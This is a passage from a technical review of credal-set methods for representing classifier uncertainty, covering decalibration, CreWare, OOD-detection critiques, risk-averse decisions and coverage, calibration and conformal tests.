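With decalibration, the goals of widening under shift and containing the truth conflict in practice. A lower α gives larger sets, which contain all the smaller ones and therefore contain the truth at least as often. But when Hofman and colleagues applied decalibration to CIFAR-10 networks, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images fell from 86.8% at α = 1 to 72.0% at α = 0.8 and 33.5% at α = 0.4. This probably explains much of decalibration's poor result in the probly benchmark, which used α = 0.5. Measuring uncertainty with the entropy difference may also have contributed. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse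 Decision Making* reports that, at α = 0.95, the AUROC on house numbers was 91.1% with the entropy difference and 94.2% with average interval width.

### Is OOD detection the right question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li and colleagues argue that using classifiers for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is fundamentally misspecified, and that the problem is not limited to the choice of score and has no easy fix. A classifier learns only to tell its training classes apart, so its uncertainty is about which of those labels to assign, while OOD detection requires knowing whether the input comes from a different distribution.

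A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label a photograph of a lynx as a cat, because a lynx looks much more like a cat than a dog. It may also be uncertain about a blurred photograph of a dog, even if the training data contained many like it. In both cases, its level of uncertainty about the label could be reasonable but misleading as a sign of whether the photograph came from the training distribution. Li and colleagues also reject detection by distance in feature space (the space of a network's internal features), because an input from outside the training distribution can have features close to those of the training data.

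The lynx example shows that every member of an ensemble can lack the relevant knowledge and still agree. This counts against the reply that a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should be higher on foreign inputs because they are the clearest case of ignorance. Hofman and colleagues give that reasoning as the intuition behind the OOD test in the probly benchmark.

Another reply is that credal sets have a different purpose. In the decalibration paper, Hofman and colleagues accept that OOD performance is only a proxy. They distinguish uncertainty about the class probabilities, which directly affects a decision, from a score for how familiar an input is, whose role in the decision is less clear.

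This second reply is convincing, but it also counts against using the AUROC to judge credal sets. When a classifier for animals and vehicles receives a photograph of a house number, there are no true probabilities over its classes for the set to contain. A scan from a new scanner, by contrast, still shows either a healthy or a diseased patient, so the set can be right or wrong. More direct tests therefore use inputs to which the original classes still apply.

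### Width on corrupted images

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, dated October 2026, tests whether credal sets widen as images become more corrupted. The researchers trained ResNet18 networks on BloodMNIST, a dataset of small blood cell images, and tested them on images with 11 kinds of corruption at five severity levels. They measured each set's size by its average interval width.

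They compared their own method, CreWare, with the credal wrapper, credal ensembling, relative likelihood, decalibration, the credal Bayesian method and CreDRO. As the corruption became more severe, accuracy fell considerably, but the other methods' sets widened only slightly, while CreWare's widened much more. A second test with CIFAR-10 and 15 kinds of corruption gave a similar result.

This is a particular problem for CreDRO, whose sets are meant to reflect uncertainty about shift. It probably arises because CreDRO's members are trained only on reweighted clean images.

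A set can be right to stay narrow even when accuracy falls. If blur removes the details that distinguish two types of cell, the correct prediction may be close to 50% for each, and a narrow set around 50% would be right because the added uncertainty is aleatoric. Width and accuracy together therefore give only indirect evidence about whether the sets contain the true probabilities, although narrow sets around confident predictions would clearly be wrong if accuracy had collapsed.

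The same networks did badly at OOD detection with other medical images. The table gives the AUROC of the entropy difference in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| OOD inputs | Credal wrapper | CreDRO | CreWare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 77.3 | 76.1 | 90.6 |
| Kidney tissue | 44.0 | 36.2 | 99.9 |
| Skin lesions | 63.7 | 60.3 | 96.2 |
| Photographs of the retina | 6.7 | 6.2 | 99.5 |
| Cross-sectional scans of the retina | 18.0 | 14.3 | 99.8 |
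| Breast ultrasound | 2.5 | 2.4 | 98.3 |

CreDRO gave the breast ultrasound image a lower uncertainty score than the blood cell image in almost 98% of pairs. Reversing the score would separate the two kinds of image very well, but it would ruin detection on CIFAR-10, and users can't know in advance whether to reverse it.

The study also bears on the doubts about CreDRO's training settings. The researchers reimplemented CreDRO with ten members and δ_G = 0.5, and trained it with the same settings as the credal wrapper, including a momentum of 0.9. After training on CIFAR-10, the two methods differed by at most 0.4 points on six OOD datasets. Both reached 91.8% on CIFAR-100 images and 92.0% on scenes, where Wang and colleagues had reported leads of about one point for CreDRO.

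A weak reimplementation of CreDRO is an unlikely explanation. On house numbers, the reimplementation reached 97.2% with ten members, close to the 97.4% that Wang and colleagues reported with 20. The credal wrapper, however, rose from 95.7% with 20 members in the earlier comparison to 97.1% with ten. The two studies may differ in other ways, such as the choice of test images, but the result supports the suspicion that most of CreDRO's gain came from better training rather than from the assumed shift.

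### Sets from nearby training examples

CreWare applies relative likelihood separately to each new input, using only the training examples that resemble it. It needs one trained network and no ensemble:

1. Remove the network's final layer and compute the features of every training example.
2. For a new input, find the 200 training examples with the closest features and give each a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with distance.
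3. Add the weights for each class k to get its evidence eₖ, and add those to get the total evidence e. The local estimate for class k is p̂ₖ = eₖ/e.
4. Accept every probability p for class k that satisfies

(p/p̂ₖ)^(eₖ) × ((1 − p)/(1 − p̂ₖ))^(e − eₖ) ≥ α

This is the formula from the earlier coin example, with the weights of similar training examples in place of tosses. The intervals form a box. Suppose class A has 70% of the evidence and α = 0.95, the value used in the OOD tests.

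| Total evidence | Interval for A |
|---|---|
| 10 | [0.65, 0.74] |
| 1 | [0.54, 0.83] |
| 0.1 | [0.22, 0.97] |

The evidence from a training example falls quickly with distance. Its weight is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance and σ is 0.55 times the typical distance between a training example and its nearest neighbour. An example at the typical distance has a weight of 0.19, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.0013. Even 200 examples at twice the typical distance would have a total weight of less than 0.3.

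CreWare's sets therefore widen by construction whenever corruption moves an image's features away from the training data, whereas an ensemble's set widens only if the members happen to disagree. But CreWare depends on the network giving unfamiliar images unfamiliar features, and Li and colleagues argue that networks can't be relied on to do this. CreWare's developers acknowledge that their method depends on feature quality, and they don't claim to have answered the critique of OOD detection.

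### What wider sets change in a decision

The paper also tests whether wide sets lead to better decisions. Its decision rule is designed to limit the CVaR of the outcomes, here the average loss in the worst tenth of cases. For each action, the rule counts only the losses above a threshold and calculates their expected value under the worst distribution in the credal set. It then selects the action with the lowest result.

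In a simulated hospital, patients are healthy or have flu or sepsis. Sending someone home costs 0 if they are healthy and 20 if they have sepsis. Intensive care costs 8 for a healthy patient and 2 for one with sepsis. Suppose the threshold is 5, and a patient with unusual symptoms has an estimated 5% probability of sepsis and is otherwise healthy. The expected cost above the threshold is 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 for sending the patient home and 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 for intensive care, so the rule sends the patient home. If the set allows a probability of sepsis from 0 to 0.6, the worst cases are 9 and 3, and the rule selects intensive care. (The simulation's third option, flu treatment, is best in neither case.)

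Only about six septic patients in the training data had a particular unusual presentation, and most of the other patients with it were healthy. An ordinary network that minimised expected cost had a CVaR of 10.2 and an average cost of 1.63. CreWare with the new rule lowered the CVaR to 6.7 but raised the average cost to 1.97. Credal wrapper sets with the same rule also lowered the CVaR, but their average cost was about three times the ordinary network's because nearly every patient went to intensive care.

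With 30 such patients in training, CreWare lost its advantage. Its CVaR was 6.49, and the credal wrapper's was 6.36. This would be expected if CreWare helps by detecting where data are scarce, although the researchers designed the simulation around that problem.

### Coverage and efficiency

Good decisions are not evidence that the sets contain the true probabilities. One can test this by measuring coverage, the share of inputs whose true distribution lies in the predicted set. Always predicting the set of all distributions gives 100% coverage, so Hofman and colleagues also measure efficiency, which is 1 minus the average interval width. In the example with six scans, the predicted intervals have 0% coverage and an efficiency of 0.965, while the wider ones have 100% coverage and an efficiency of 0.65.

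For relative likelihood, Wilks' theorem gives a rough idea of the coverage to expect at each α. With plenty of data and one unknown parameter, a set at α = 0.15 contains the true value about 95% of the time, while a set at α = 0.95, a common setting for OOD detection, contains it only about 25% of the time. The theorem's conditions don't hold for typical neural networks, so these percentages are only a guide, but they suggest that an α chosen for its AUROC could give poor coverage.

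Even with a reasonable α, a particular set can exclude the true probability. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* includes a driving simulation with α = 0.15, in which a car crashes in each hazardous cell of a map with probability 0.1. After n observations of a cell without a crash, the upper bound on this probability is 1 − 0.15^(1/n). The bound is 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. The last interval excludes the true value, and there is a 12% chance of observing a hazardous cell twenty times without a crash.

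Images don't come with true class probabilities, so researchers use the votes of many annotators instead. In CIFAR-10H, about 51 people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. ChaosNLI, which has the same task as MultiNLI, has 100 labels for each pair of sentences. Hofman and colleagues trained networks on single labels and checked whether the credal sets contained the vote shares.

On CIFAR-10H, decalibration had a better combination of coverage and efficiency than the credal wrapper, credal deep ensembles and the credal Bayesian method. It did better than relative likelihood at high coverage and roughly matched it at moderate coverage. On ChaosNLI, it matched relative likelihood at high coverage and credal ensembling at low coverage. The credal wrapper and credal deep ensembles had low coverage there, with no setting to raise it. Decalibration is therefore among the better methods on this more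 direct test, although it did poorly at OOD detection. Its main advantage is that changing α gives almost any balance between coverage and efficiency.

Relative likelihood also has an adjustable α, but its search for plausible networks misses some. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, the last six of 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 were about 10% accurate at α = 0, the same as guessing. At α = 0.2, they were already 85% to 90% accurate. A set that includes the predictions of untrained networks, each biased towards a different class, can easily have high coverage but gives little information about the input.

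Vote shares are imperfect substitutes for true probabilities. If a class has a true probability of 0.01, there is a 60% chance that none of 51 annotators will choose it, which would make its vote share exactly 0. Softmax gives every class a positive probability, so unless the computer rounds tiny probabilities to 0, a box made from an ensemble has lower bounds above 0 and excludes any vote shares that include a 0, however accurate the ensemble's members are. This may partly explain the low coverage of ensemble methods. Measuring coverage with a small tolerance would help to check this.

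CreWare doesn't have this difficulty, because a class's lower bound is exactly 0 if none of the 200 nearest examples belongs to it. CreWare reportedly combines high coverage with good efficiency on CIFAR-10H, but the exact zeros may account for some of that. All these tests use clean images from the same source as the training data, so they don't show whether the sets still contain the true probabilities under shift.

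When a dataset has no vote shares, researchers can create the true probabilities themselves. To test decalibration with TabPFN, Hofman and colleagues trained a random forest on tabular data, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth and drew new labels from them. TabPFN learned from these labels, and its sets were small and often contained the forest's probabilities. The true probabilities are known exactly in this setup, but the forest's relationship between inputs and classes may be simpler than the real one.

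### Tests that need only ordinary labels

Even one label per input can show that some sets must be wrong. If every interval for a class contains its true probability, then over many inputs the share belonging to that class must lie between the average lower bound and the average upper bound, apart from chance variation. In the example with six scans, the average predicted interval is [0.765, 0.80], but only 63% of many such scans would be healthy, so one label per scan would be enough to reject these sets.

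Mortier and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, extend this idea to a formal test for ensembles. A predictor p is calibrated if, among all inputs for which it gives the same prediction, each class occurs as often as predicted:

P(Y = k | p(X) = q) = qₖ for every class k and prediction q

One test checks whether at least one weighted average of the ensemble members' predictions is calibrated, using the same weights for every input. Such a test can draw artificial labels from the averaged prediction, which is calibrated for those labels by construction. If the calibration error on the real labels is much larger than it usually is on the artificial ones, the test rejects calibration.

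A calibration test that uses the same member weights for every input can reject a set that contains the true probabilities. Suppose the true probability of "healthy" is 0.9 for scans from an old scanner and 0.3 for those from a new one. Member 1 predicts 0.9 and 0.6, while member 2 predicts 0.6 and 0.3. The hull of their predictions contains the truth for both scanners, but no fixed weights match it, because the old scanner requires all the weight on member 1 and the new one requires all of it on member 2. *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens et al., 2025) therefore lets the weights depend on the input.

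Passing even this test is only weak evidence that a set contains the true probabilities. If half of the scans have a 0.9 true probability of being healthy and the other half 0.5, a model that predicts 0.7 for all of them is calibrated, since 70% are healthy overall. A set from 0.69 to 0.71 then passes the test but never contains the true probability. Failing is stronger evidence that a set misses some true probabilities, because these are always calibrated and a set that always contains them should pass, apart from statistical error.

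### Conformal credal sets

Conformal prediction can guarantee a chosen level of coverage. Hofman and colleagues explain that its usual form works with any classifier and gives a set of labels that includes the correct one with high probability. In *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024) adapt conformal prediction to produce sets of distributions. Their method needs data whose labels are distributions, such as vote shares.

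A simple version starts with n calibration examples that the network has not trained on:

1. For each example, compute the total variation distance between the network's prediction and the label distribution.
2. Sort the distances and choose r, the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here ε is the error rate the user will accept.
3. For a new input, form the set of all distributions within r of the network's prediction.

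With 19 calibration examples and ε = 0.1, r is the 18th smallest distance. If r = 0.25, the set for each new input contains every distribution within 0.25 of the prediction. This set is closed and convex, so it is a credal set.

The set is guaranteed to contain the new input's label distribution with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning that changing their order doesn't change their joint probability. The new example's distance is then equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks among all the distances. With probability at least 18/20, or 90%, it is among the 18 smallest and therefore no larger than r.

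The guarantee holds even if the network is badly biased, because the bias increases the distances on the calibration examples, which makes r larger. This is a major advantage over ensembles. But the guarantee is an average over inputs, so the sets could miss the truth for every member of a subgroup that makes up 10% of the population and still have 90% coverage overall. The guarantee is also about the vote shares in the data, which can differ from the true probabilities when there are few annotators.

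In this simple version, all sets have the same radius r, so the radius can't be used to rank inputs for OOD detection. The sets can have 90% coverage even though using r as the score gives an AUROC near 50%, the reverse of the example with six scans. Dividing each distance by an estimate of the input's difficulty makes the radius vary between inputs and keeps the coverage guarantee.

The proof fails when the new scan comes from a scanner absent from the calibration data. The new scan's distance may tend to be larger than the others, so the ranks are no longer equally likely. If the network's predictions are off by more than 0.25 for half of the new scanner's scans, coverage for that scanner is 50%, and more calibration scans from the old scanners would not correct this. Reweighting the calibration examples can restore the guarantee if one knows how much more or less common each kind of input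 has become. But like the reweighting in CVaR, it can't account for a kind of input that never occurs in the data. Developers would need calibration scans from the new scanner, each labeled by several experts.
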